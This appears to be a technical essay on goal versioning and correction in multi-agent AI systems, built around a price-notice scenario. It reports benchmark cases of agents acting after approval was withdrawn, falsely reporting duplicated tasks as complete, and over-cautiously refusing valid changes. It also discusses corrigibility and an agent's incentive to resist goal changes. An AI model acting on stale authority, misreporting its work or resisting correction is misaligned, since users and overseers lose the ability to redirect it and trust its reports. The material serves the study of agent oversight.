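At 10:06 the French subagent learns that the EU is no longer part of the goal and tries to release the capacity it reserved. Its request carries version 7, so the mail service rejects it, and other jobs can't use the capacity. The Spanish subagent has the same problem with the customer database, where it can neither finish its price changes nor undo them.

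Workflow software has a similar problem. In Temporal, a platform for long-running programs, cancelling a workflow also cancels its cleanup code before that code starts. According to Temporal's *Cancellation scopes*, programmers have to put the cleanup code in a section that the cancellation doesn't reach.

One solution is to issue the cleanup as new work. The orchestrator creates a task under version 8 to release the French capacity and assigns the task to any free subagent. Kafka, a widely used message system, handles abandoned transactions this way. When a program restarts and its predecessor has left a transaction open, Kafka should raise the epoch before aborting the transaction. Apache Kafka's *TransactionCoordinator does not bump epoch when aborting open transactions* reports that an early version aborted it under the existing epoch, so the old program was never fenced off. If the old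 transaction had already begun to complete, the new program waits for it to finish, according to Apache Kafka's *KIP-98*.

The new subagent needs to know what the old one left behind, such as the reservation number and which 60 Spanish customers have the new price, so the system must keep these details outside the old subagent's context. The new subagent must also either finish the price change or undo it. If the new price still applies in Spain and the user only wanted to stop the letters, it should enter the remaining 40 prices. Otherwise, it should restore the old price for the first 60. "Leave out the EU customers" could mean either, so the orchestrator has to ask the user.

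Under Zhu and Wang's rule, which suits such handovers, cancelling a subgoal removes its future effects but doesn't count as evidence that the work is finished. Recovery needs an explicit replacement subgoal, which has to pass the same checks as any other new one.

The second solution is to give the old subagent a narrow permission to clean up. The subagent already has the reservation number, so nobody has to pass the details on. Temporal's protected section works roughly like this, but it doesn't limit what the code inside it can do, so a careless programmer could include code that sends a letter. The single-use reservation that Santos-Grueiro designed for approvals is a safer model, because it covers one exact effect and expires. The register could let the French subagent release the one reservation whose number it has, once, before 10:10. The mail service would accept that request and keep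 refusing everything else marked 7. Until the permission expires, though, version 7 can still cause an effect, so the system can't yet report without qualification that the old goal has ended. Narrow permissions also suit the database poorly, because the subagent would need a separate one for each of up to 60 changes.

The third solution is *staging*, in which the system holds effects back until a final check, so that there is less to clean up. Atomix groups actions that have to succeed or fail together. It carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the group fails. It holds emails until the group commits and sends the agent a message that they are queued.

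Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with 500 emails that should not have been sent because the work behind them had failed or been rejected by the system. Atomix let none through. Saga-style compensation let 400 through, because it acts only after an email is sent. Both delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two other gated methods also let none of the invalid emails through, so the result supports staging in general, not only Atomix. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent.

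None of these tests involved a change of goal, but *Cordon*, a similar system, includes the user's intent in its check. In *Cordon* (2026), the rule for a group of actions T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ contains the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force. E is the set of external effects, and W and D are local state that the system can restore. At 10:05 the intent in Cₜ changes, so a group of French letters that is still waiting fails the check.

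Staging adds delay. If all 12,000 letters formed one group, none would have gone out by 10:05, but customers in Canada would also have to wait for the last letter. A group for each country is a reasonable compromise. The French reservation can't wait at a gate, because the subagent needs a real answer from the mail service to know whether there is capacity. Releasing a group can also fail partway through, after some of its letters have gone. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this unless the tools support a joint commit.

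It makes sense to combine the methods for the price notices. The system can stage the letters by country and issue the remaining cleanup under version 8. It then needs narrow permissions only where the old subagent has details available nowhere else.

### The letters to Italy

At 10:05 the system doesn't know whether the mail service has sent the 100 letters to Italy. Trofimov and Novikov describe three ways to go wrong in this position:

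- Repeating the request may send the letters twice.
- Assuming that it succeeded may leave customers without a letter.
- Compensating for it may correct letters that never went out.

The third mistake is the most tempting under version 8. If the letters never went out, a correction would tell 100 Italian customers about a price change they hadn't heard of. The first mistake becomes a danger at 10:20, when version 9 brings the EU back and the orchestrator is due to write to the Italian customers again.

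The system should therefore look up what happened before it does anything else. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that checking the external state before a retry significantly reduced duplicate effects in every setting tested. But finding no letters doesn't prove that none will go out. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that an empty result can mean the request failed, is still running, or finished but isn't visible yet.

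Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, leading models repeated the effect in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in transit, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

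Li also proved that lookups alone can't guarantee that a job is done exactly once. Suppose a request to send a customer a letter times out. The request may never take effect, or it may take effect after the agent has stopped waiting. Until it takes effect, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. An agent that finishes the job in the first case has to send the request again, so it also sends it again in the second, and the customer gets two letters.

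The proof doesn't apply if the delay has a known limit. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking avoided duplicates and finished the task in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs.

A goal version can supply the missing limit. Once the mail service has version 8 and refuses requests marked 7, any version 7 request it hasn't already accepted can never take effect. The system should therefore install version 8 at the mail service before it looks up the Italian letters, and then decide what to do. The lookup still has to allow for delayed records, since the list of sent mail in Li's simulation was two minutes behind.

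A request that the mail service accepted before 10:05 is a separate problem. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check permission when they accept a request from those that check when the effect happens. With the first kind, withdrawing permission later doesn't stop an accepted request, so the system has to wait for the service to report a final outcome.

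An outside provider that can't check goal versions may still accept an *idempotency key*, like the one in SoundGate. The program sends the same key each time it repeats a request, so the provider acts on the request only once. When Li added support for these keys to every service, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

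The key must therefore not contain the goal version. If it did, a letter to Italy under version 9 would have a different key from the same letter under version 7, and the provider would send both. The key should identify the price change and the customer, and the goal version should go in a separate field. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends keeping a fixed identifier for the operation separate from the record of which permission version authorised it.

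When no lookup can settle what happened, the method of Zhu and colleagues keeps a list of every state that fits the evidence and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Resending the Italian letters is unsafe if they have already gone out, and correcting them is unsafe if they haven't, so the system has to wait or ask a person. The method depends on a complete list of how each service might behave, which a company seldom has. Until someone finds out whether the 100 letters went out, the orchestrator should report them to the user as unknown, separately from the 600 confirmed as sent.

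## Whether models recognise superseded work by themselves

In a simpler design, the orchestrator would forward the user's message, "leave out the EU customers", to every subagent and rely on the subagents to drop the old work. If they did so reliably, the mail service would seldom have anything to refuse.

A subagent may not notice that such a message affects the letters it is writing, or it may notice and still not carry the change through. A clearer message mainly helps the subagent notice. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure one or both of these failures, and in most of them a user changes a request partway through the job.

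### Requirements that change during a conversation

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux from existing tasks in coding, maths, database queries and similar areas. A simulated user introduces the requirements over many turns, replaces some and withdraws others. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would lower the grade. After the last change, the user asks for the answer without repeating which requirements still apply.

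Eight models did 125 tasks in this form, and also received the final version of each task in a single message. They earned full marks on 57.6% to 64.0% of the tasks with the single message, but on only 18.4% to 26.4% in the hardest conversations.

The length of the conversations explains little of this drop. In a control with Qwen3.5-122B, the user gave the final task at the start and spent the other turns confirming that nothing had changed. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message. Conversations with the same number of turns in which the task did change scored 0.469.

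A further experiment with the same model, on conversations of medium difficulty, separates knowing the current goal from acting on it.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final task in a single message | 0.778 |
| The conversation and the exact final requirements | 0.549 |
| The conversation and a list of current requirements kept by another model | 0.467 |
| The conversation in compacted form | 0.392 |
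| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| The conversation with older parts summarised | 0.354 |

Giving the model the exact requirements, so that it no longer had to work out which ones still applied, recovered 0.182 of the 0.411 points lost, a little under half. Failure to notice the changes can't explain the rest. The old conversation was still in the context, where conclusions based on a requirement can remain after it is withdrawn. The researchers read individual runs and found that models often correctly left out a withdrawn requirement. In function calls, a common mistake was to put a replacement value in the wrong field.

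The list in the third row comes from StateForge, a system in which a model updates the requirements after every turn and deletes conclusions that rested on withdrawn ones. The researchers couldn't show that it beat a plain recap of the conversation made with the same number of model calls. In a separate test with live tools, changes to the goal lowered the score by 0.103 points, but the loss disappeared when the user restated the whole goal at the end, so knowing the goal seems to have been enough there. The orchestrator should send its subagents the complete text of version 8, because a subagent that gets only the correction has to combine it with the old goal itself.

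### Updates in a model's own notes

Noticing a change is harder when the model no longer has the original messages. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) first used artificial histories with plainly worded updates, such as "X is now Y". Leading models answered every question correctly when they had the whole history. In real conversations, where people often mention a change only in passing, GPT-5.4 answered 92% of 78 questions correctly with the full text. It answered 77% correctly when it had to rely on notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session.

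The 300-character limit is tight, so Patel also tested longer notes, using GPT-4.1 mini and 25 of the questions. Increasing the number of sessions from about 2 to 48 lowered accuracy from 68% to 28%, and accuracy stayed at 28% when the notes could be 24 times as long. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest benefit from longer notes.

Often the new fact was no longer in the notes. For example, when asked where someone named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. The scores therefore mix lost facts with outdated ones. Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep its notes current, and its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78 in a single training run.

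A goal register makes a change of goal the easier kind of update, because the correction has an explicit number and text. A subagent can look it up even if its notes don't include it.

### First reactions and final results

An agent can also acknowledge a correction but leave the old goal in the software it is using. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route.

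The example comes from InterruptBench, which has 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. More than halfway through each task, the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. The researchers tested six models. They also ran every task without the interruption and graded the result against the final goal, to measure how often an agent would succeed by ignoring the user.

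Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, completed 89 of the 165 tasks after receiving a correction, but only 4 when it never received the correction. For added requirements, the figures were 91 and 22. The model therefore used many of the messages. Mistral Large 3 succeeded on only about 23% of tasks after an added requirement. Messages withdrawing a detail made less difference, because agents often succeeded without them. No run gave the agents the final goal from the start, so the remaining failures include tasks that the models couldn't have completed anyway.

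Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, measured an agent's first reaction to a revision separately from its final result. Their benchmark, DynaRev, has 181 web tasks with revisions that add a requirement, replace one, or replace one only if a condition holds (“if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable”). Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a set stage of the task, such as seeing the search results. A judge model then decides whether the agent's next few actions fit the revision.

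Across five models, the agents' first reaction was correct 66.8% to 69.4% of the time, but they met every requirement in only 28.2% to 43.1% of the tasks. A correct first reaction also only weakly predicted success. Agents met an average of 58.7% to 72.0% of the revised requirements after a correct first reaction and 46.5% to 69.6% after an incorrect one. The difference was under five percentage points for four of the five models. In one run, the agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose the more expensive one.

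Some of these failures have little to do with revision. On 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, the researchers compared adding them gradually with giving them all at the start. Gradual delivery gave a better result in 32% of the pairs, a worse result in 28% and the same result in 40%. The judge may also have mislabelled some first reactions, which would make those reactions look less useful than they are.

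In a test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the way the agent received the revision affected its performance. When the software rewrote all the instructions so far into one current version and left the browser as it was, the average share of requirements met rose from 0.647 to 0.718, and the agent needed fewer steps. Resetting the browser lowered the score to 0.586 because the agent had to repeat work that was still good. Clearing the interaction history alone made almost no difference, so the harm that old text did in IntentFlux may not carry over to web tasks, where the page shows the current state.

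### Subagent reports from before the change

The orchestrator also has to judge whether reports from its own subagents are outdated, because nobody marks them. For example, a subagent may report at 10:12 that the German letters are ready to post, and this report looks like any other.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks in which a result arrives late. A main agent gives parts of a job to subagents and keeps working, while the test software holds back one result until the job has reached a planned state. In one task, the main agent negotiates a purchase and saves an agreement at $42. An older offer then arrives, and the agent should keep the agreement. In another, a subagent reports that a security fix has passed its tests, but the tests ran on a version of the code that has since changed.

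The score for each response is

100 × (P + Q) / 2

where Q, from 0 to 1, rates the final state and P averages up to four marks for the process. These cover making the necessary changes, keeping valid work, avoiding forbidden changes and repeating the necessary checks. In one run, an agent added late requirements to a research proposal, kept the original aims and ended with a correct proposal, but never properly checked it. No change was forbidden in that task, so P was 2/3, Q was 1 and the score was 83.3.

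The nine agents had overall scores from 19.2 (Gemini 3 Flash High) to 45.1 (Claude Sonnet 5). On the 25 tasks with outdated results, the average was 40.2, and the same two agents had the lowest and highest scores, 13.8 and 53.4. Agents did much worse with repeated messages, averaging 8.6. With the price notices, an orchestrator that acts twice on one report could order the same letters twice. Some low scores come from stopping early, because an agent scores zero if it ends the job before the message arrives.

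The agents did use the messages. For three of the agents, Zeng and colleagues scored a continuation that the same model wrote without seeing the late result. These continuations scored 3.7 to 16.1, while the agents' normal responses scored 19.2 to 39.7. A program written specifically for each event scored above 96, so a nearly perfect response was possible.

When Zeng and colleagues told the same three agents to rebuild the remaining plan after every result, the agents' scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they used 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers don't report whether the agents followed the instruction, so the agents may have ignored it or made new plans that were no better.

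Version numbers would let ordinary code make part of this judgement. If the subagent's report carries version 7, the code can label it outdated before the orchestrator's model reads it. The model would still have to decide what to do with the report, and Async-RBench didn't test whether such a label helps.

### With a notice, with a status tool and with no signal

An agent may also continue after someone withdraws an approval. Santos-Grueiro, who proposed the rule for checking authority at the moment of the effect, also tested whether models would stop by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The models' instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held.

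During each task, someone withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either got no signal, received a factual notice with its next result, or had a tool for looking up the current status. No check blocked the final change in these runs. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36 unless otherwise noted, in which the agent completed the task without valid authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Looked up the status after the change |
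|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs.

A timely notice was almost enough for the three strongest models. It helped Gemma and Qwen less, although in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, Qwen had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive. Similarly, no message to the subagent could have stopped the letters to Italy at 10:05.

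The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did, but Sonnet looked up the status in a third of its runs and went wrong in 22 runs. An orchestrator that lets subagents decide when to check the goal register would get similarly uneven results, so the program around each subagent should check it instead.

Without a signal, some failures were unavoidable because the agent could not have read anywhere that an approval had been withdrawn. In 14 of the 36 runs, however, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in 8 of those 14 runs, and Gemma failed in 13.

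Warnings can also make models too cautious. In another experiment, each agent received a validation result for a prepared change and had to commit it or abort, with no chance to check again. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 changes flagged as invalid, but it also committed none of the 54 valid ones. Sonnet committed none of the flagged changes and 22 of the valid ones. Qwen committed nearly everything, including 207 of the flagged changes. Real agents can usually check again, so the experiment probably exaggerates the problem, but a vague warning at 10:05 might still stop the Canadian letters along with the German ones.

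### After a refusal

How a model responds to a blocked change also matters, because the remaining work has to continue. Santos-Grueiro repeated the service tasks with a check that blocked every change without valid authority. In 42 of the 108 runs for each model, the agent could still finish properly, for instance by preparing the change again from current data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's provider refused 13 of its 42 runs, which count as failures. In the other 66 runs, the agent had no permitted way to continue, so the correct response was to stop.

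The researcher also gave the agents programming tasks in which they had to fix a bug, run the tests and publish the result to a production system. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, the owner withdrew the approval after the agent had read it and didn't tell the agent. None of the agents checked the status again before trying to publish, and the system rejected all 12 attempts. In 11 runs the agent then published to a staging system, where developers try out software before release, and in the other run it stopped.

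Publishing to the staging system was a proper response because it had its own approval, but the release instructions had told the agents to do this if they lost approval for production. The runs show that strong models can follow a written fallback, but not that they would find a suitable one themselves. For the price notices, the subagents' instructions should therefore specify what to do when the mail service reports a newer goal version, for example to stop the batch, keep the drafts and ask the orchestrator for a new task.

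Agents also differed in their first step after a refusal. In a set of ticket tasks, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet read the current state before trying again in all 20 runs, and later made 19 authorised changes. In similar tasks, Qwen repeated the refused request.

### An old plan marked version 8

Repeating a request unchanged does little harm, because the mail service refuses it again. The orchestrator's model could do more harm by treating the refusal as an ordinary fault. Software often rejects requests over an expired password, a missing field or an old format, and a capable agent learns to correct the fault and continue. If the model handles "goal version out of date" the same way, it may change only the version number and reissue the same tasks under version 8, with the German customers still on the list.

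The mail service accepts these letters because their version number, 8, matches the current one. The number records only which version someone assigned to the work, so the service can't use it to check whether the content serves that version. This can happen without the agent intending to get around the user. Like the agent that left the old starting point in the map, it has registered the change in one place and kept the old goal in another.

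None of these benchmarks measured how often agents reissue an old plan under a new version number, but the gap between first reactions and final results in DynaRev makes this failure plausible.

Lineage makes the mistake easier to catch. PlanFence compares the inputs behind a plan with the current ones, and the old country plan would still link to version 7 whatever version number the new tasks carried. But if the orchestrator writes a new plan with version 8 in its context, the plan links to version 8 and passes the check, even if the model copied the old list of countries into it. The links record which inputs the model received, but not whether it followed them. A model can also act wrongly on current inputs. When Chen and colleagues left the requirement unchanged, 28 of the 30 recorded decisions were correct.

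To catch an old plan sent with a new version number, a system has to check the content. This is easy for the 10:05 change, because each letter has a country and the mail service can refuse any country that version 8 excludes. A change such as "make the tone friendlier" has no field to compare, so a person or another model would have to read the letters. The orchestrator's software can also make the mistake less likely by handling version refusals separately from other errors. It can discard the refused task and ask for a new one based on the text of version 8, instead of passing the refusal to the model as a failed call to repair.

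### Correction and the subsystems an agent creates

The idea that a correction should reach every part of a system is older than language-model agents. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators correct it, even though a rational agent has reasons by default to resist. For example, an agent that cares only about sending all 12,000 letters expects to send fewer if the user changes the goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

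Soares and colleagues require an agent to cooperate with its programmers and also to preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. An orchestrator that obeyed the user but started subagents that nobody could redirect would fail the second requirement.

Goal versions help meet the requirement about subsystems. If the orchestrator or one of its subagents creates a helper for the German batch at 10:07, the helper inherits version 7 from its task. The mail service then refuses the helper's letters, whether the helper noticed the change, misunderstood it or never received it. The user doesn't need a list of helpers or a way to contact each one. This works only if the helper's tasks carry the right version number and its effects pass through a receiver that checks that number.

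A version check can't make the orchestrator write a plan that serves version 8, and it gives the orchestrator no reason to pass on the user's message accurately or leave the user free to change the goal again. These behaviours depend on how the system responds to correction. Soares and colleagues also want a corrigible system to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. If the mail service stopped checking versions after an update, the orchestrator might be the first to find out, but the version numbers on its tasks wouldn't prompt it to tell anyone.

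The researchers tried to solve the underlying problem through the agent's utility function, the mathematical statement of what it values. The function should make the agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. One approach gives the agent a compensating reward when the shutdown instruction arrives. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing the instruction, and if it is too large, the agent gains by bringing it about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *New paper* (2014), which reported that no proposal had met all the requirements. Researchers still use those requirements. Nayebi (2026) restates them and explains that they are appealing because a system can remain open to correction without anyone having to specify all human values.

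None of the 2026 benchmarks gives an agent a stake in the old goal. The failures they record look like lost information, conclusions left over from the old goal and incomplete changes, and the strongest models nearly always held back when a notice reached them in time. This is encouraging evidence about cooperation in ordinary tasks, but it is little help in predicting how a system with its own reasons to continue under version 7 would behave. The mail service could still refuse that system's letters as long as they carried the old version number.

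## What versioning costs

Issuing a goal version takes almost no work, because the register only adds 1 to a counter. Using the number takes more work, because the mail service has to check every letter, even on days when nobody changes the goal. The system also has to send each new version to the components that rely on it and redo the work that the change affects. If changes arrive faster than the system can redo the work, the job may never finish.

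For the calculations below, suppose a subagent needs ten minutes to write the 100 letters in one task. The 120 tasks then take 20 hours of model time, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of elapsed time with three subagents working in parallel.

### About a millisecond per letter

Measurements exist for three of the checks described earlier.

| System | What the researchers compared | Added cost | Setting |
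|---|---|---|---|
| SoundGate | Writes through an external gate and writes without one | 1.1 ms per write (median) | Customer-service tasks of 30 to 40 seconds |
| CommitGate | Its own check and a simpler one that uses the same evidence | 0.17 to 0.63 ms per request | Requests that take 47 to 57 ms in total |
| RETIRE | A model server with version checks and one without, with no revisions | 1.05% of decoding time, in which the model writes its output | One request at a time, 128 tokens of output |

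SoundGate's figure is the easiest to apply to the price notices. Khan ran 20 customer-service episodes with the gate and 20 without. The gate released every legitimate write, and the median episode took 37.3 seconds with the gate and 37.9 without, so any delay it added was too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

CommitGate's figure is smaller partly because Santos-Grueiro compared two systems that both check authority. A company with no such check would also add much of the remaining 47 to 57 ms, which is the time spent issuing a reservation, using it and saving the records.

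An early version of RETIRE kept its checks active all the time, which slowed decoding by 5.25%. Zhang and colleagues then reduced this overhead by limiting the extra checks to long processing steps, where a superseded run could otherwise continue for seconds.

The delay a gate adds depends mostly on how it stores its decisions. SoundGate decides in less than a microsecond, but the request also has to reach the gate, which may have to save the decision before replying.

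| Where SoundGate keeps its records | Median delay per letter | 12,000 letters, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| In memory, on the same machine | 0.05 ms | 0.6 seconds |
| On disk, saved before each reply | 9.7 ms | 1.9 minutes |
| On three copies of the gate, with an emulated network round trip of 10 ms | 21.5 ms | 4.3 minutes |

Even the slowest arrangement adds about 0.4% to 20 hours of model time. A gate can also handle several letters at once. With 128 clients sending requests at the same time, SoundGate saved its decisions to disk in batches and admitted about 12,000 requests per second.

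The programming work is harder to estimate. SoundGate's wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but Khan thinks the real effort is in finding every tool in a company's software that can cause an outside effect.

### Locking the goal or checking it again

As described earlier, a system can lock shared data while an agent works or check the data again when the agent saves its result.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, compared both methods with an unguarded system on three small jobs. The checking method, snapshot isolation, used about 8% more tokens on a job where one agent wrote a plan and another carried it out. This difference appeared only when Khan paired runs with the same random seed. Without pairing, the systems' token use was too similar to distinguish them on any of the three jobs.

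Locking was more expensive when several agents needed the same data. When three agents passed along a support ticket, locking raised the cost to 1.6 times the unguarded figure with GPT-4o and to at most 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median session with Claude took 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5. Locking added almost nothing on the other two jobs. In one of these, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, and both methods dropped the reviewer's result in every session, so the low cost doesn't include getting the review done.

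Khan also measured how the cost of checking grows as agents compete for the same data. Over 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini, the fitted line was

extra tokens = 0.1% + 108% × a

where a is the share of attempts that the system rejects. Each rejection therefore costs about one repeated piece of work. If the 10:05 change caused the system to reject all three tasks in progress, that would be 3 of 123 attempts, and the job would use less than 3% more tokens.

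Locking a goal register uses tokens and, worse, can delay the user's changes. If a subagent held a lock on the goal while it wrote to German customers, the user might have to wait ten minutes to save "leave out the EU". Checking the goal again instead lets the user's change through immediately and leaves the extra work to the subagent.

### Announcing a change or asking before each action

The register can announce every new version to all components, or each component can ask for the current version just before it acts. Chen and colleagues, who built PlanFence, estimate how many bytes of version information each method sends per protected action, meaning an outside effect that has to pass a check:

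W_announce ≈ ρ(N − 1)c_h

W_ask ≈ νd(c_r + c_e)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ρ is the number of changes to shared items per protected action.
- N is the number of agents, so each announcement goes to N − 1 others.
- c_h is the size of one announcement to one recipient.
- d is the number of items that the action depends on.
- c_r is the fixed size of one query and its reply, and c_e is the extra size of one item's version information.
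- ν is the number of rounds of queries per action. It is 1 if nothing has changed and can be 2 if the agent has to replan.

The two methods send the same amount when the rate of changes is

ρ* = νd(c_r + c_e) / ((N − 1)c_h)

Above this rate, agents send less data by asking than by announcing changes. Suppose an announcement takes 200 bytes, a query with its reply takes 400, and each action in a five-agent system depends on one item and needs one query. Then ρ* is 400 / (4 × 200) = 0.5, so agents send less data by asking when there is more than one change for every two actions.

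Chen and colleagues measured both methods with five agents, eight shared items and delays recorded on a mobile network. They replayed earlier decisions without calling a model, so the waiting times cover only coordination.

| Changes per action | Wait per action, announcing | Wait per action, asking | Traffic, announcing | Traffic, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
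| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

When agents ask, the wait stays between 143 and 237 ms, because an action needs the same few exchanges no matter how often the items change. When the register announces, the wait grows with every change. Asking becomes faster somewhere between one and four changes per action. The formula for ρ* can't predict that point because it counts bytes, not time. At one change per action, asking sends less data but still takes longer.

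Batching announcements reduces the wait but defeats their purpose. With one change per action, sending announcements only every 16 steps cut the wait from 187 to 37 ms, but 600 of 630 actions then followed outdated plans.

Traffic also depends on how many items a component queries. When each action depended on one item, PlanFence's traffic stayed at 8.1 KiB as the number of shared items grew from 8 to 128, while the traffic of a method that queried every item grew from 16.4 to 81.7 KiB. When an action depended on all eight items in a small system, querying them separately was no better than querying them together.

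The objective changes once over the 12,000 price notices, a rate far below any plausible crossover, so the register should announce version 8. Because an announcement can get lost, the mail service also needs a lease. With the 30-second lease described earlier, it would renew about 800 times during the job, compared with 12,000 queries if it checked before every letter.

A system could also skip version checks and write a new plan before every action. Chen and colleagues put the added time for the model call at about 0.6 seconds per action, and the model would still need the current inputs. In their live workflows, where the requirement changed once, a task took 5.7 seconds and 10,600 tokens with PlanFence, compared with 4.9 seconds and 9,200 tokens with the method that followed the outdated plan. Most of that difference probably comes from the extra planning call that the outdated plan made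 necessary.

### Resending the whole plan

A version number takes a few bytes, but the plan it refers to may run to thousands of tokens. *Token Coherence* gives the cost of sending a document to every agent at every step as

n × S × |D|

where n is the number of agents, S the number of steps and |D| the length of the document in tokens. For five agents, 50 steps and a plan of 8,192 tokens, this comes to 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged text.

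The invalidation signal described earlier instead lets agents fetch the plan only when they need it. The paper proves that this reduces the number of tokens by a factor of at least S / (n + W) if the plan changes W times and S is larger than n + W. With five changes, the factor is 50 / 10 = 5, so the agents would receive at most 409,600 tokens. In simulations without language models, the reduction was 95.0% when the document changed in 5% of the steps and 84.2% when it changed in half of them.

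These figures leave out the cost of rereading the plan at each later model call, so the saving on a real bill could be much smaller. Model providers make rereading cheaper by storing results for text they have already processed, but only if the prompt begins with exactly the same text. A goal version at the top of the prompt would break the match whenever the version changed. It is cheaper to keep the version number in a separate field and put the goal text after the material that stays the same.

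For the price notices, the signal would save more on the list of 12,000 customers than on the short text of the goal.

### The expected cost of starting again

Suppose every revision forces the system to restart a task from the beginning. Let T be the length of the task in hours, λ the average number of revisions per hour, and E the average time until the task is finished. The calculation also assumes that revisions arrive independently at a constant rate, that restarting takes no time, and that the revised task is as long as the original.

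1. The chance that an attempt finishes without a revision is e^(−λT), and it then takes T hours.
2. If a revision arrives after x hours, with x less than T, the system has lost x hours and needs another E hours on average. Taking both cases together gives E = Te^(−λT) + ∫₀ᵀ (x + E)λe^(−λx) dx.
3. Working out the integral gives E = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ + E(1 − e^(−λT)).
4. Solving for E gives

E = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ

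The average grows exponentially with the length of the task, because a long task rarely finishes before a revision interrupts it. With one revision an hour, a 30-minute task has a 61% chance of finishing uninterrupted, while a four-hour task has only a 1.8% chance. The last column below is for a system that divides the task into half-hour stages and keeps every finished stage, so that a revision destroys only the current one.

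| Length of the task | Average time, full restart | Average time, half-hour stages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.7 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 2 hours | 6.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 4 hours | 54 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 8 hours | 124 days | 10.4 hours |

Shorter stages lose less work but require more saving and checking. If each stage adds c hours of overhead, the best length is roughly √(2c/λ), as long as stages are short compared with the time between revisions. With one minute of overhead and one revision an hour, this is about 11 minutes, close to the length of a task in the price notices.

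In practice, users would abandon an eight-hour task long before 124 days had passed, and revisions usually destroy less work than the formula assumes. Many leave part of the work valid, and selective recomputation can keep that part. If only one revision in four destroyed all the work and the others destroyed none, the effective rate would be 0.25 per hour, and the four-hour task would take 6.9 hours on average. Revisions also tend to stop once users have what they want, and some shorten the job, as leaving out the EU does. But revisions may also cluster, because a user watching the output is likely to correct it several times in a row.

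The formula also treats the restart itself as free. Zhang and colleagues divide the delay on a model server into two parts:

T_abort = T_tail + T_full

T_tail is the time until the server can stop the old run, and T_full is the time the new run needs to process its whole prompt. RETIRE shortens both by stopping the old run sooner and letting the new run reuse its results for the text they share. In a test where the revision arrived while the server was still processing the prompt, the median time to the first new token fell from 1,127 to 951 ms. When the server's ordinary cache still held all the shared text, RETIRE gave no speedup and was up to 2% slower. It helped most when other work had pushed that text out of the cache.

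### Twenty-four interruptions in two minutes

A one-second delay hardly matters for one revision, but delays build up when revisions come in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of coding-agent records that contained 751 interruptions. In those two minutes, users or software interrupted three parallel jobs 24 times, in three bursts of eight.

| | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
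|---|---|---|
| Final versions that produced output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Tokens delivered from superseded runs | 40,499 | 0 |
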